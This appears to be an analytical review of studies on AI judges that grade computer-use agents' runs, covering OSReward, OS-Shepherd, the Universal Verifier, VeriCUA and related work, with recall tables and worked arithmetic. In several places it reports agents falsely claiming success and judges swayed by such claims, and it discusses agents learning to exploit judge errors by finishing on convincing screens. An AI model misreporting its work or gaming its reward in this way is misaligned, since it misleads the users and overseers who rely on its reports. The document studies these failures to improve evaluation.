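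The hard set, OSReward-Hard, contains 284 of these runs. Sun and colleagues deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%, and the reported recalls imply 198 failures and 86 successes. The annotators had disagreed on most of the runs. Senior reviewers re-examined every candidate and corrected 18 labels. The failures tend to look like completed tasks, and the successes often took a roundabout route.

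The benchmark labels failures by what went wrong in the agent (planning, action, perception or memory), not by how many requirements the run broke, so it does not identify near misses. Some of the published cases are clearly near misses. One agent reached the right Yahoo Finance page for Nvidia but misread the share's beta, a measure of volatility. Another recommended a documentary from 2017 as recently popular. Other cases are further from success, such as a run that repeatedly failed to insert images into a drawing and then saved the file anyway.

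### Mostly lenient judges

Sun and colleagues tested 27 general-purpose models as judges, all with the full text and the last five screenshots of each run. The table shows six of them:

| Judge | Success recall | Fail recall | Success recall, hard set | Fail recall, hard set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% | 87.8% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
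| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |

Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge, but its accuracy fell from 89.7% on all runs to 69.7% on the hard ones. It accepted 60 of the 86 hard successes and 60 of the 198 hard failures, so half of the hard runs it accepted had failed. Of its about 105 errors on the whole benchmark, 86 were on the hard set, and it was right on about 97% of the other 735 runs. An overall accuracy near 90% is therefore a poor guide to how a judge handles runs that look finished.

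On average, the 27 judges recognised 93% of successes and 77% of failures, and only four were better at recognising failures than successes. Sun and colleagues report three false acceptances for every false rejection, and about two for every one among the strongest judges. The recall figures for all 27 judges imply a pooled ratio closer to four to one. The imbalance is partly due to the benchmark containing more failures than successes. Opus 4.8 has similar error rates on both, wrongly accepting 11% of failures and wrongly rejecting 9% of successes.

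In about two-thirds of all the mistakes, a judge accepted a run that had stopped short of the goal, like the one that left the cereal in the cart. A wrong size would fall into a smaller category, where the agent does the wrong thing but the record looks plausible. The paper describes accepting incomplete tasks as every judge's most common error, making up at least 48% of its mistakes. That cannot be true of GPT-5.2, because its recalls imply about 45 false acceptances and 119 false rejections.

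GPT-5.2 is the clearest example of a strict judge. It catches more hard failures than Opus 4.8 but rejects 60 of the 86 hard successes. Its balanced accuracy on the hard runs is 53.8%, little better than chance. GPT-4o scores about the same, 53.9%, but makes the opposite error of accepting failures. GPT-5.2 was also strict in the ExeVRM tests, where it accepted only two-thirds of the successes.

Judges of phone agents make similar errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) attributes some false acceptances to partially completed tasks and overlooked constraints, such as "cheapest" or a specific date. It attributes some false rejections to changes that the screen does not show and to overly strict criteria.

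These results seem to conflict with those on AgentRewardBench, where recent models reject many successes. One difference is that most AgentRewardBench failures were runs that hit the step limit, which are easier to recognise. GPT-4o wrongly accepted only 13% of failures there, compared with 31% here. The OSReward prompt is also fairly forgiving. Under it, the judge decides whether the agent "reasonably completed" the task, and detours and retries do not by themselves make a run a failure. And some of the successes that judges reject on AgentRewardBench may be mislabelled.

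### What makes them lenient

To find out what the verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues removed or changed one part of the input at a time:

| Change to the input | Change in accuracy | Verdicts changed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remove all thoughts and actions | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove only the thoughts | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Show different screenshots | Less than 0.5 points | 5–7% |

The loss from removing all the text was several times larger on the web, where the last few screenshots often do not show what the agent typed. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of screenshots rose from one to sixteen. Varying the screenshots changed 5–7% of verdicts, no more than the 6–9% that changed when the same judge was rerun on the same input with some randomness in its output.

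Sun and colleagues conclude that judges follow the agent's account of a run more than the screen, so a confident claim of success fools them. The experiment supports the first part better than the second. Accuracy fell without the text, so the text helped more often than it misled. If 22.7% of verdicts changed and accuracy dropped by 7.2 points, about 15% of verdicts went from right to wrong and about 8% from wrong to right. Some of the 8% is noise, and we can't tell from these figures how many of the corrected verdicts had been false acceptances. Actions are also evidence. In the jacket run, "select L" is the clearest sign that the size is wrong.

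A comparison with ExeVRM, whose judge does not see the agent's text, gives stronger support. Before training, ExeVRM's Qwen3-VL 8B model accepted 50% of successes and rejected 86% of failures. In OSReward, a model of the same name and size also reads the agent's text, and it accepts 99.8% of successes and rejects 59.9% of failures. The runs and prompts also differ, so the text may not explain the whole difference, but a judge's leniency depends on more than the underlying model.

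*Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) recounts the most direct test of whether an agent's claims sway judges. Khalifa and colleagues rewrote only a web agent's reasoning and found that judges accepted more failures when it described progress that hadn't happened. Prompts meant to prevent this also lowered recall. The OSReward prompt already tells judges that the action history may wrongly claim success, but a simple warning is evidently not enough.

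Two smaller checks of judges fit this account. In *WindowsWorld* (2026), the judge made false acceptances when an action looked successful in the history but another window hid the result. It still agreed closely with people on whether a run had reached individual checkpoints (a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In *MobileGym* (2026), a judge was wrong about 11.9% of a trained agent's runs and 8.5% of the untrained agent's. *MobileGym* attributes the difference to the larger number of statements in the trained agent's runs, but the difference is only seven errors against five.

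Running the judge differently did not help much. More reasoning raised accuracy by 2.8 points for the weakest model tested and 0.4 for the strongest. A majority vote of the top three judges gained only about one point over the best single judge, because the three judges tend to be wrong about the same hard runs.

### Training on failures that agents really made

The training set, OS-Shepherd-100K, contains nearly 100,000 verdicts with written reasons, drawn from about 70,000 runs. Sun and colleagues used models to write some of the tasks, but every failure comes from an agent's actual attempt at a task. They did not create failures by editing successful runs or by giving old runs new instructions, as in ExeVRM.

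They deliberately collected many failures because existing collections contain too few. They ran agents from several model families on the web, Ubuntu and Windows, and added public datasets, which supplied about 48% of the verdicts in the initial pool. The web runs contained the most failures; judges called only 45% of these runs successful. Failures make up 41% of the final set for the first stage of training.

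Strong judges labeled the runs, producing 321,631 verdicts, or about four per run. A run entered the training set only if its verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of runs met both conditions.

This filter avoids the main source of invalid negatives, since nobody assumes that a run failed just because someone altered it. But it drops near misses that the judges disagree on, and it adds those that every judge wrongly passes to the training set as successes. The second case may be uncommon, since at least one of the pooled judges gave the right verdict on 99% of the OSReward runs. However, each training run has only about four verdicts, so unanimous mistakes are probably more frequent there. Sun and colleagues say that the labels proved reliable in practice but do not give an error rate.

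The first of two training stages was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to reproduce the selected judgments and their reasons. Most of the reasons came from Gemini 3.1 Pro because mixing several judges' styles had made early training unstable.

The second stage used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes. To find them, Sun and colleagues looked for runs that the model misjudged in its most likely answer but sometimes judged correctly when they sampled several answers. They also kept some ordinary successes so that the model would still accept successful runs. The model wrote eight judgments for each training example, and each judgment received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for bad formatting.

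The reward penalises false acceptances and false rejections equally, so the push towards strictness comes from the choice of training examples. Suppose 60 of 100 runs with a certain ambiguous ending succeeded. A judge that can't tell the successes from the failures gets the most reward by accepting them all. If the training set includes three times as many of the failures, it has 60 successes and 120 failures with that ending. The judge then gets more reward by rejecting them all, so it becomes stricter without getting better at telling them apart.

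### Before and after

Sun and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model and a 35-billion-parameter one with the same data and method. Each started from an untrained Qwen3.5 model of the same size:

| Judge and runs | Success recall, before | Success recall, after | Fail recall, before | Fail recall, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9B, all runs | 98.9% | 86.6% | 59.9% | 86.0% |
| 9B, hard set | 97.7% | 66.3% | 14.1% | 57.6% |
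| 35B, all runs | 92.4% | 85.0% | 74.5% | 86.2% |
| 35B, hard set | 83.7% | 68.6% | 36.9% | 60.1% |

After training, the 9B judge rejects about 151 more of the 579 failures, but also about 54 more of the 440 successes. Its balanced accuracy rises from 79.4% to 86.3%. The 35B model was already less lenient, so training changed it less. It rejects about 68 more failures and 33 more successes, and its balanced accuracy rises from 83.5% to 85.6%. The two trained models perform almost equally well on the full benchmark.

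Most of the 9B judge's remaining errors are on the hard set. The recalls imply that it accepts 84 hard failures but only 81 failures in the whole benchmark, which includes the hard set. Those numbers can't both be exact, perhaps because the scores come from separate runs of the judge, but they suggest that it rejects nearly every failure outside the hard set. Its false rejections are more spread out, with 29 among the 86 hard successes and about 30 among the other 354.

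The hard successes often took a roundabout route, so the judge may be treating detours as failures, as ExeVRM appears to do. OSReward's data could be used to check this directly, because each successful run has a human efficiency rating. If the trained judge rejected inefficient successes more often than efficient ones, and the untrained judge did not, the training would be the likely cause. The paper does not include this comparison.

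The paper does not report precision. If 43% of runs succeed, as in OSReward, or only 10%, the arithmetic gives:

| Judge | 43% succeed, before | 43% succeed, after | 10% succeed, before | 10% succeed, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9B | 65% | 82% | 22% | 41% |
| 35B | 73% | 82% | 29% | 41% |

If 100 of 1,000 runs succeeded, the untrained 9B judge would accept 99 of the successes and 361 failures, while the trained one would accept 87 successes and 126 failures. For someone who only needs a set of good runs to train on, removing 235 failures is well worth losing 12 successes. Even so, most of the runs the trained judge accepts would be failures.

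On the hard set, the 9B judge's precision rises only from 33% to 40%, while accepting every run would give 30%. OS-Copilot's *OS-Shepherd-35B-A3B*, the larger model's page, warns that the model may still miss fine-grained visual failures, especially in hard cases. It may therefore miss a wrong jacket if the only sign is an L on the order page.

The trained judges are cheap to run. At OSReward's average run length, 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with the 9B model and $4,000 with Opus 4.8.

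### Results on other benchmarks

Sun and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with those of the checking programs in OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, three benchmarks that supplied no training tasks. The OS-Shepherd models agreed with the programs more often than any other open judge on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and were close to the best commercial models on WebArena.

The gain came mainly from catching failures. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where most runs succeeded, the 9B judge caught far more failures than general Qwen models, which tend to call nearly everything a success. On WebArena, where most runs failed, the judge before training agreed with the program less often than one that always answers "failure" would have, but training fixed this. Model size does not seem to explain the leniency, since the general Qwen judges remained lenient from 30 billion to 397 billion parameters.

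It is harder to tell how many successes the trained judge rejects on these benchmarks. Sun and colleagues report accuracy and fail recall for each one, but mention only "a little less success recognition elsewhere". Mistakes by the checking programs could also favour a strict judge. AgentRewardBench showed that WebArena's program rejects many runs that experts consider successful, and a strict judge that rejects the same runs is scored as correct. A fair test of whether the improvement carries over to websites would use human labels and report recall for both successes and failures.

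Long runs remain a problem for judges in general. In the OSWorld test, 88% of the errors made by eight judges were false acceptances. The judges' false-acceptance rate rose from 20% to 37% on runs of more than 16 steps, and their accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Sun and colleagues think the last five screenshots can't confirm that a long task is complete. They tested up to sixteen screenshots and found no overall benefit from adding more, but the average included short runs, where extra screenshots would add little.

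### Discernment or a moved threshold

A judge can reject more failures because it has learned to recognise them or because it now requires more evidence before accepting any run. Training cut the 9B judge's false-acceptance rate from 40% to 14%, and its success recall was 86.6%, so the judge was fairly selective in the runs it rejected. If it had reached 14% by randomly rejecting runs it used to accept, it would have had to reject about two-thirds of them, and its success recall would have fallen to about 35%.

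But the untrained model may already have been able to make that choice. Many models find a doubtful run less likely to have succeeded than a clear success and still call both successes. The recalls alone can't show what the untrained model would have done with a higher threshold, but a standard model from signal detection theory gives an estimate. It assumes that the judge assigns each run a score, that the scores of successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge accepts every run above a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves measures how well the judge tells the two groups apart. If *z*(*x*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *x* of a bell curve lies, then

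distance = *z*(success recall) + *z*(fail recall).

Training changed this distance from 2.54 to 2.19 for the 9B judge on all runs, and from 2.09 to 2.13 for the 35B judge. By this measure, neither judge got much better at telling successes from failures, and the whole gain in balanced accuracy could have come from the change in threshold. With a threshold high enough to reject 86% of failures, the untrained 9B judge would still have accepted about 93% of successes, more than the trained judge does.

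That estimate is fragile because it depends on the untrained judge having rejected only five successes (a success recall of 98.9%). If it had rejected ten, the estimate would be 88%, about the same as the trained judge's result. The estimate also assumes that scores follow bell curves, which real scores may not. So the calculation can't establish that training made the 9B model worse at telling successes from failures, but it does show that a seven-point rise in balanced accuracy isn't enough to prove that a judge has become better at it.

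In the paper's appendix, Sun and colleagues report that reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, left overall discrimination essentially unchanged but raised fail recall and lowered success recall. It also produced most of the shift on the hard set. They credit supervised fine-tuning with most of the gain in accuracy, but correcting a very lenient threshold also raises accuracy, so this stage may not have improved discernment either. The tests on other benchmarks use only the final models, so they can't separate the effects of the two stages.

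The evidence therefore suggests that fine-tuning mainly moved the threshold for judging a run successful, and for the 35B model this may be almost the only effect. Fine-tuning may also have improved the ability to tell successes from failures. To settle this, researchers could record the untrained model's probability of success for each run, choose the best threshold on a separate set of runs, and compare the result with OS-Shepherd. If the two did equally well, developers could adjust the threshold instead of training the model, provided its probabilities were stable enough to use.

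The result also helps explain ExeVRM, whose training started from a harsh model. In both cases, training on a fairly even mix of successes and failures moved the judge towards balance. How lenient or harsh the model was at the start may matter more for that shift than whether the failures were synthetic or real.

### What strictness costs when an agent learns from the judge

A developer who filters runs can replace a lost success by collecting another. In reinforcement learning, a rejected success also counts against the behaviour that produced it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a formula for the combined effect of both errors under group-relative policy optimisation. Let *J* be the success recall minus the false-acceptance rate, and let σ be the standard deviation of the judge's rewards. The average weight given to truly successful attempts then exceeds the average weight given to truly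 failed ones by

gap = *J* / σ.

A larger gap means that training favours real successes more strongly, and at a gap of zero the agent learns nothing. *J* is also twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so training raised it from 0.59 to 0.73 for the 9B judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on noisy rewards, uses the same quantity. But σ depends on how often the agent succeeds, and this changes which judge is better. Applying the formula to the recalls on all OSReward runs gives:

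| Share of attempts that succeed | Gap, untrained 9B | Gap, OS-Shepherd-9B | Gap, perfect judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1.18 | 1.77 | 3.33 |
| 43% | 1.24 | 1.46 | 2.02 |
| 90% | 2.31 | 1.79 | 3.33 |

The stricter judge, OS-Shepherd, gives a much better signal when the agent is weak, but the lenient one does when the agent succeeds 90% of the time. In 1,000 attempts by such an agent, OS-Shepherd would reject 86 of the 100 failures but also 121 of the 900 successes, so most of the attempts it rejected would be correct. The two judges give equally good signals when about 71% of attempts succeed.

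This calculation keeps the error rates fixed as the agent improves, although a larger share of a strong agent's failures are near misses. If its failures are as hard to catch as those in the hard set, and its successes are as easy to recognise as before, the gap at a 90% success rate is 0.85 for the untrained judge and 1.16 for OS-Shepherd, so the stricter judge is better even for a strong agent. The right amount of strictness therefore depends on both the number and kind of failures the agent still makes.

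The formula also treats errors as random, with the same chance of a mistake on every success and every failure. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) added errors of this kind to the rewards for a small language model. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.4 with correct rewards, 47.8 when the checker had a 10% false rejection rate, and 46.8 when it had a 10% false acceptance rate. False acceptances lowered the score more, though both effects were small.

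A judge makes systematic mistakes about near misses, and an agent can learn to exploit them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot experiment in which training with a learned reward model raised task success by 10.2 points but also raised the rate at which the robot handled the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's own record of success did not significantly increase that error. A judge can also become too strict. In another example from the same review, optimising the instruction for a model that detects success cut its false-acceptance rate on a set of demonstrations from 26.1% to 0%, but the model then recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

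Sun and colleagues do not train an agent with OS-Shepherd, so we don't know which of its errors an agent would learn from. If the judge mostly rejects successful runs with detours, the agent might learn to take shorter routes, which would do little harm. If it rejects successful runs because the final screen does not clearly confirm the result, the agent might learn to finish on a screen that looks convincing, whether or not the order is right.

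## The Universal Verifier: strictness from scoring rules

Developers can also make a judge stricter without training it. In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues released the Universal Verifier, which has an ordinary model, normally GPT-5.2, make a fixed series of small judgments. About 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts control the process. One researcher developed them over three weeks and 32 experiments, checking each version against human labels.

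### From the instruction to two verdicts

The verifier first uses only the instruction to write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. For the jacket task, it might give two points each for finding a rain jacket, choosing size M, staying under $80, choosing delivery by 14 June and placing the order. An earlier version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and tended to invent criteria that suited whatever the agent had done. Some criteria are conditional. If the user would accept size L when M is sold out, the rubric has a criterion for each case, and the verifier drops the one that doesn't apply.

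The model first scores the rubric using only the agent's actions and text. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, picks the most relevant few per criterion and notes what they show. A delivery date therefore reaches the model even if it appeared 30 steps before the end. The model scores the rubric again with these notes, and a screenshot overrides anything the agent wrote. If the two rounds of scores differ, the agent may have made a false claim. A separate pass looks for side effects, such as a pair of gloves the user didn't request.

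The process score is points earned divided by points available. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The size L order earns 8 of 10 points, a process score of 0.8, but its outcome verdict is no.

The two verdicts also separate the agent's mistakes from problems it could not control. If size M is sold out and the agent reports this without buying a substitute, it gets full process credit, but the outcome is a failure because the user has no jacket. If it silently buys size L instead, it loses the process points for size, and the outcome is also a failure. The verifier scores each criterion independently, so an agent that opens the wrong jacket and then selects size M loses points only for the jacket.

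Other rules keep the verifier from being too harsh. The outcome verdict ignores trivial differences, such as a price of $5.95 rounded to $6. An agent that finds no booking option on any page may reasonably report that online booking is unavailable. But an agent that names the best hockey team in a conference fails if it checked only one of the two divisions.

### What the rules and the model each contribute

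In-house annotators labelled 140 runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent, on WebTailBench tasks. Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier with WebJudge and the judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, which reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. The balanced accuracies below are calculated from the reported error rates. The verifier's results with GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 come from a separate experiment on the same runs.

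| Judge | Model | False-acceptance rate | False-rejection rate | Balanced accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 65.5% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 73.0% | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 72.5% | 0.44 |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 68.0% | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-4o | 36% | 12% | 76.0% | 0.53 |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.1 | 17% | 15% | 84.0% | 0.68 |
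| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 83.5% | 0.64 |

When both use the same model, the verifier makes fewer errors of both kinds than WebVoyager's judge. With GPT-4o, for instance, false acceptances fall from 45% to 36% and false rejections from 24% to 12%. Raising the threshold for acceptance cannot reduce both, so the scoring rules seem to improve the judge's ability to tell successes from failures, whereas OS-Shepherd's training may mostly have moved the threshold.

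The near-zero false-acceptance rate depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.2 makes all three judges strict, as it did in the ExeVRM and OSReward tests. With GPT-4o, the same rules accept more than a third of failures. GPT-5.1 reaches about the same balanced accuracy as GPT-5.2, but its errors are split almost evenly between false acceptances and false rejections. Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design, but that explanation fits the gain in balanced accuracy better than it fits the strictness.

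These results probably overstate the verifier's performance, because its developer used the same 140 runs to improve it. The set also contains only about 59 failures, so even if the verifier rejected all of them, its true false-acceptance rate could still be 6%. The failures also come from a weak agent, Fara-7B. The verifier found that this agent makes about one false or invented claim per run on WebTailBench, and much of the verifier's design is aimed at catching such claims. The false-acceptance rate for near misses alone is unknown.

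### The changes that moved agreement most

Over the 32 experiments, agreement with the human labels rose from a kappa near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues attribute roughly half of this gain to better rubrics, though they call the estimate anecdotal.

The early rubrics wrongly included "phantom criteria", requirements the user never asked for. In one task, the agent had to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the run scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

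Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling*, also blame unstated requirements for overly strict judging. Their system, AdaptRubric, starts with a general checklist for the type of task and adds at most two items, each based on an explicit phrase or value in the instruction. Across eight models and 1,409 runs, its average success recall was 86.5%, compared with 80.2% for two earlier judges, at about the same precision. An agent trained with AdaptRubric as its reward gained 4.23 points in task success, which is direct evidence that rubric-based judges can help in reinforcement learning.

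Rosset and colleagues also let an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, try to improve the verifier. Starting with blank prompts, it reached about 70% of the human expert's quality in 5% of the time. It mostly patched individual errors, while the expert derived general rules, such as separating minor complaints from critical failures. When the agent started from the expert's version, it improved on it. Its most effective change was to require the outcome judge to name a specific critical problem before rejecting a run that earned at least 95% of the rubric's points. The size of this effect is uncertain, because repeated tests of identical prompts gave kappas from 0.64 to 0.71.

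### When annotators read the verifier's reasons

The second test used 106 Fara-7B runs on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. At least two outside annotators judged each run, first without seeing the verifier's verdict and then after reading it along with its reasons. The reported rates imply these counts:

| Human labels | Successes | Accepted by the verifier | False-rejection rate | False-acceptance rate | Cohen's kappa |
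|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reading the verdict | 29 | 11 | 62% | 5% | 0.39 |
| After reading the verdict | 17 | 11 | 35% | 4% | 0.63 |

The verifier's verdicts are the same in both rows. Its false-rejection rate fell because the annotators changed their minds about runs they had called successful. Of 34 individual changes, 31 were from success to failure, which matched the verifier's verdict.

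In at least some of these changes, annotators caught near misses they had overlooked. One task was to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. An annotator accepted the run because the agent had set the right filters, then learned from the verifier's output that a cheaper car was visible in the results. In another run, the agent found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. Other annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation. Researchers could measure how often this happens by showing annotators equally detailed arguments for wrong verdicts.

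The choice of labels affects the paper's main claim, that the verifier agrees with humans about as well as humans agree with each other. That claim rests on a kappa of 0.58, calculated with the later labels. On the earlier labels, the verifier's kappa is 0.39, while the annotators' agreement with each other is 0.57.

### Fara-1.5: a filter that can keep near misses

*Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the Universal Verifier to select runs for training a family of web agents. An agent built on GPT-5.4 produces the runs by attempting tasks on live websites. To be kept, a run must have a process score of at least 0.8 and an efficiency score of at least 4 out of 5, and the agent must have asked the user before any irreversible step that needed permission.

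Awadallah and colleagues don't report what share of runs the 0.8 threshold discards, but their benchmark results allow a rough estimate. On an updated WebTailBench, 79.6% of the GPT-5.4 agent's runs reached the process threshold, but only 57.4% had a successful outcome. If training runs were similar, the threshold would discard about a fifth of them, and at least 28% of those it kept would have unsuccessful outcomes.

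Some of those failures are harmless to imitate, such as a run where the agent correctly reported that an item was sold out. Others may be near misses. The size L order, with a process score of exactly 0.8, would pass the correctness filter. If the rubric had four equally weighted criteria instead of five, the same order would score 0.75 and fail. Whether a near miss enters the training set can therefore depend on how many criteria the rubric has.

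The Fara-1.5 models learn by imitating the runs that pass, so wrongly rejecting a success costs only another run, about $1 in the previous version of the pipeline. If a near miss is wrongly accepted, the models learn to imitate a failed run. Requiring a successful outcome as well would be safer, with an exception for runs in which the website blocked an agent that otherwise did everything right.

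When a task changes data on a simulated website they built, Awadallah and colleagues compare the site's database before and after the run. A model then checks that the agent made the requested change and no others. They consider this less error-prone than the Universal Verifier and prefer it wherever they can simulate the task.

### Rubrics written from labelled runs

*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) introduces RubricForge, a method in which a model writes the rubric using runs with known outcomes. It starts from a generic rubric in the style of G-Eval, an earlier judge with handwritten criteria. The model judges a set of training runs, reads the ones it misjudged along with their true labels, and rewrites the rubric. The version that does best on a separate set of runs becomes the final rubric. After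 that, each verdict takes a single call.

On 62 customer-service runs, the judge accepted 9 of the 52 failures with the generic rubric and 6 with the new one. That is a third fewer, a difference of only three runs, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half as many. In one of the three, the agent announced that it had booked a flight after the booking tool returned a payment error. The judge also rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs with either rubric. The new rubric's balanced accuracy is about 54%, so it would make a poor reward.

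Their other test uses WebShop, the simulated shop, which grades each purchase from 0 to 1. On 56 runs, the new rubric's scores ranked the purchases slightly better than the generic rubric's did (rank correlation 0.410 against 0.370), but in a sample this small the improvement could be due to chance. The new rubric's scores were also further from the true grades than the generic rubric's, by 0.048 on average.

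The right measure depends on how developers use the scores. Group-relative policy optimisation subtracts the group's average, so a judge that scores every run 0.1 too high does no harm. With a fixed threshold such as Fara-1.5's 0.8, the same error can cause bad runs to be accepted. The false acceptances on WebShop (22 of 47 failures with the new rubric and 23 with the generic one) are weak evidence about near misses, because the paper defines success as any purchase with a grade above zero.

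### Leaving a requirement undecided

A judge that has to answer yes or no must guess when the record lacks the evidence. VeriCUA, a framework released in October 2026 by researchers at Google and the University of Hong Kong, can instead mark a requirement as met, unmet or unknown. The agent's own claim is never enough for "met". "Unmet" requires contrary evidence from at least two separate checks, so missing evidence alone does not count against the agent.

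When the framework can inspect the device or computer after the run, it gives no verdict if an essential requirement remains unknown. On phone tasks from AndroidWorld, it decided 82% of runs and was right about 95% of those. In reinforcement learning, developers could leave the undecided runs out of the group, so that training neither rewards nor penalises them.

On recordings, the framework still marks requirements as unknown but always gives a final verdict. If the task remains unresolved, it falls back on the model's initial judgment, based on the last five screenshots and the agent's text. This happened on 23% of WebArena runs.

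The framework's results on OSReward show how much the instructions given to a judge can change its strictness. All three rows use Gemini 3 Flash, and the recalls follow from the reported accuracies and counts:

| How the model judges | Success recall | Fail recall | Success recall, hard set | Fail recall, hard set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OSReward's standard prompt | 97% | 79% | 86% | 44% |
| VeriCUA's first impression | 77% | 91% | 57% | 75% |
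| VeriCUA's final verdict | 80% | 93% | 63% | 74% |

The first impression is much stricter than the standard prompt, although the model reads mostly the same material in a single pass. Gathering more evidence then recovers some of the rejected successes without accepting many more failures. The final verdicts have higher balanced accuracy than the standard prompt on the hard set (68.3% against 65.2%), but lower balanced accuracy on all runs (86.3% against 88.2%) because the framework rejects too many ordinary successes.

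The search can find near misses that are not visible in the final screens. In one recorded phone task, the agent chose a park although a map 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. Two of three simpler judges accepted the run. In a web task, the last screenshot showed cheap shoes, but the text outline of the page also listed prices above the limit.

The framework can also help researchers collect reliably labeled failures for training. Of 625 OSReward runs labeled failures on first impression, 101 (16%) were actually successes. After further inspection, 179 of the 625 kept that label, and 13 of those (7%) were successes. Keeping only these 179 runs more than halves the share of wrong labels but also discards most of the real failures.

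### The same runs under two rules

Some apparent harshness comes from disagreement about what counts as success. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) had judges assess the same AgentRewardBench runs under two rules. The judges decided whether the agent had probably completed the task under the first rule, and whether the record supported that conclusion under the second. Everything else stayed the same, including the task's criteria and the evidence.

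With a model called Astra as the judge, the first rule gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a success rate of 26.7% and Qwen2.5-VL 18.3% on 300 tasks. The second rule gave them 14.5% and 13.2%. Claude's lead fell from 8.3 percentage points to 1.3, although neither agent's behavior had changed. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and the same evidence, the lead fell only from 6.0 points to 4.8, a drop that could be due to chance.

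When Wang, Xue and colleagues let Astra answer "unresolved", it did so for 23.2% of Claude's runs and 12.7% of Qwen's. A judge that must say yes or no under the second rule counts all of these as failures, which penalises Claude more. If the jacket order was correct but the run's record never shows the selected size, a judge following that rule is right to reject the run. An evaluator who wants to know whether the user got the right jacket, however, will count this as a false rejection.

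More evidence can settle such cases as either successes or failures. In the AgentRewardBench task about the item in the second row and second column, Astra accepted both agents' runs under the first rule and neither under the second. After Wang, Xue and colleagues added the page layout, it correctly accepted only Claude's run under both rules. In another task, Qwen had ordered the right laptop, but the confirmation gave the laptop's model name instead of the name in the instruction. When the researchers told Astra which button Qwen had clicked, it judged the purchase to be wrong. It accepted the order only after seeing the product page, which linked the two names.

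The definition of a completed task also affects the gap between agents' scores. Claude led Qwen by 10.7 points on these tasks under the human labels, but by only 0.7 points under the benchmarks' own programs. In Rosset and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 led Fara-7B on WebVoyager by 16 points under that benchmark's judge and by 33 points under the Universal Verifier's outcome verdicts. On WebTailBench, the verifier narrowed the lead from 23 points to 17. A stricter rule therefore doesn't lower every agent's score by the same amount.

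Measuring a judge's harshness requires the judge and the labels to follow the same rules, for instance on whether a side effect makes a run a failure or whether a price limit includes delivery. However, a judge that misreads size M as size L is wrong under any of these rules.

### Scoring rules compared with a trained judge

The Universal Verifier made 65 model calls in a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria, though a smaller model can handle the 47 calls that rate screenshots. At that rate, the 43,200 verdicts in the training run described at the start would need about 2.8 million calls. OS-Shepherd needs one call to a small model for each verdict. The Universal Verifier is therefore easier to justify for filtering a dataset once than for scoring every attempt during reinforcement learning.

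In return, the verifier can use evidence from the whole run, while OS-Shepherd receives only the last five screenshots. The verifier's rubric also shows which requirement failed, so a developer can spot a phantom criterion and remove it. A trained judge could have both advantages if it received screenshots chosen for each requirement and gave a separate verdict on each requirement.

Rules are easier to move to a new website because they need no new training data, but their error rates change with the model that applies them. A developer who replaced GPT-5.2 with GPT-4o would go from accepting almost no failures to accepting more than a third of them under the same rules. Any change of model therefore requires a new check against human labels, on both successes and failures.

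VeriCUA and OS-Shepherd can be compared more directly because both have results on OSReward. On all runs, VeriCUA and OS-Shepherd's 9-billion-parameter model both have a balanced accuracy of 86.3%. On the hard set, VeriCUA leads by 68.3% to 62.0%, although part of that lead may come from the model it runs on. VeriCUA uses about 350,000 tokens per run, roughly ten times as many as three simpler judges combined.
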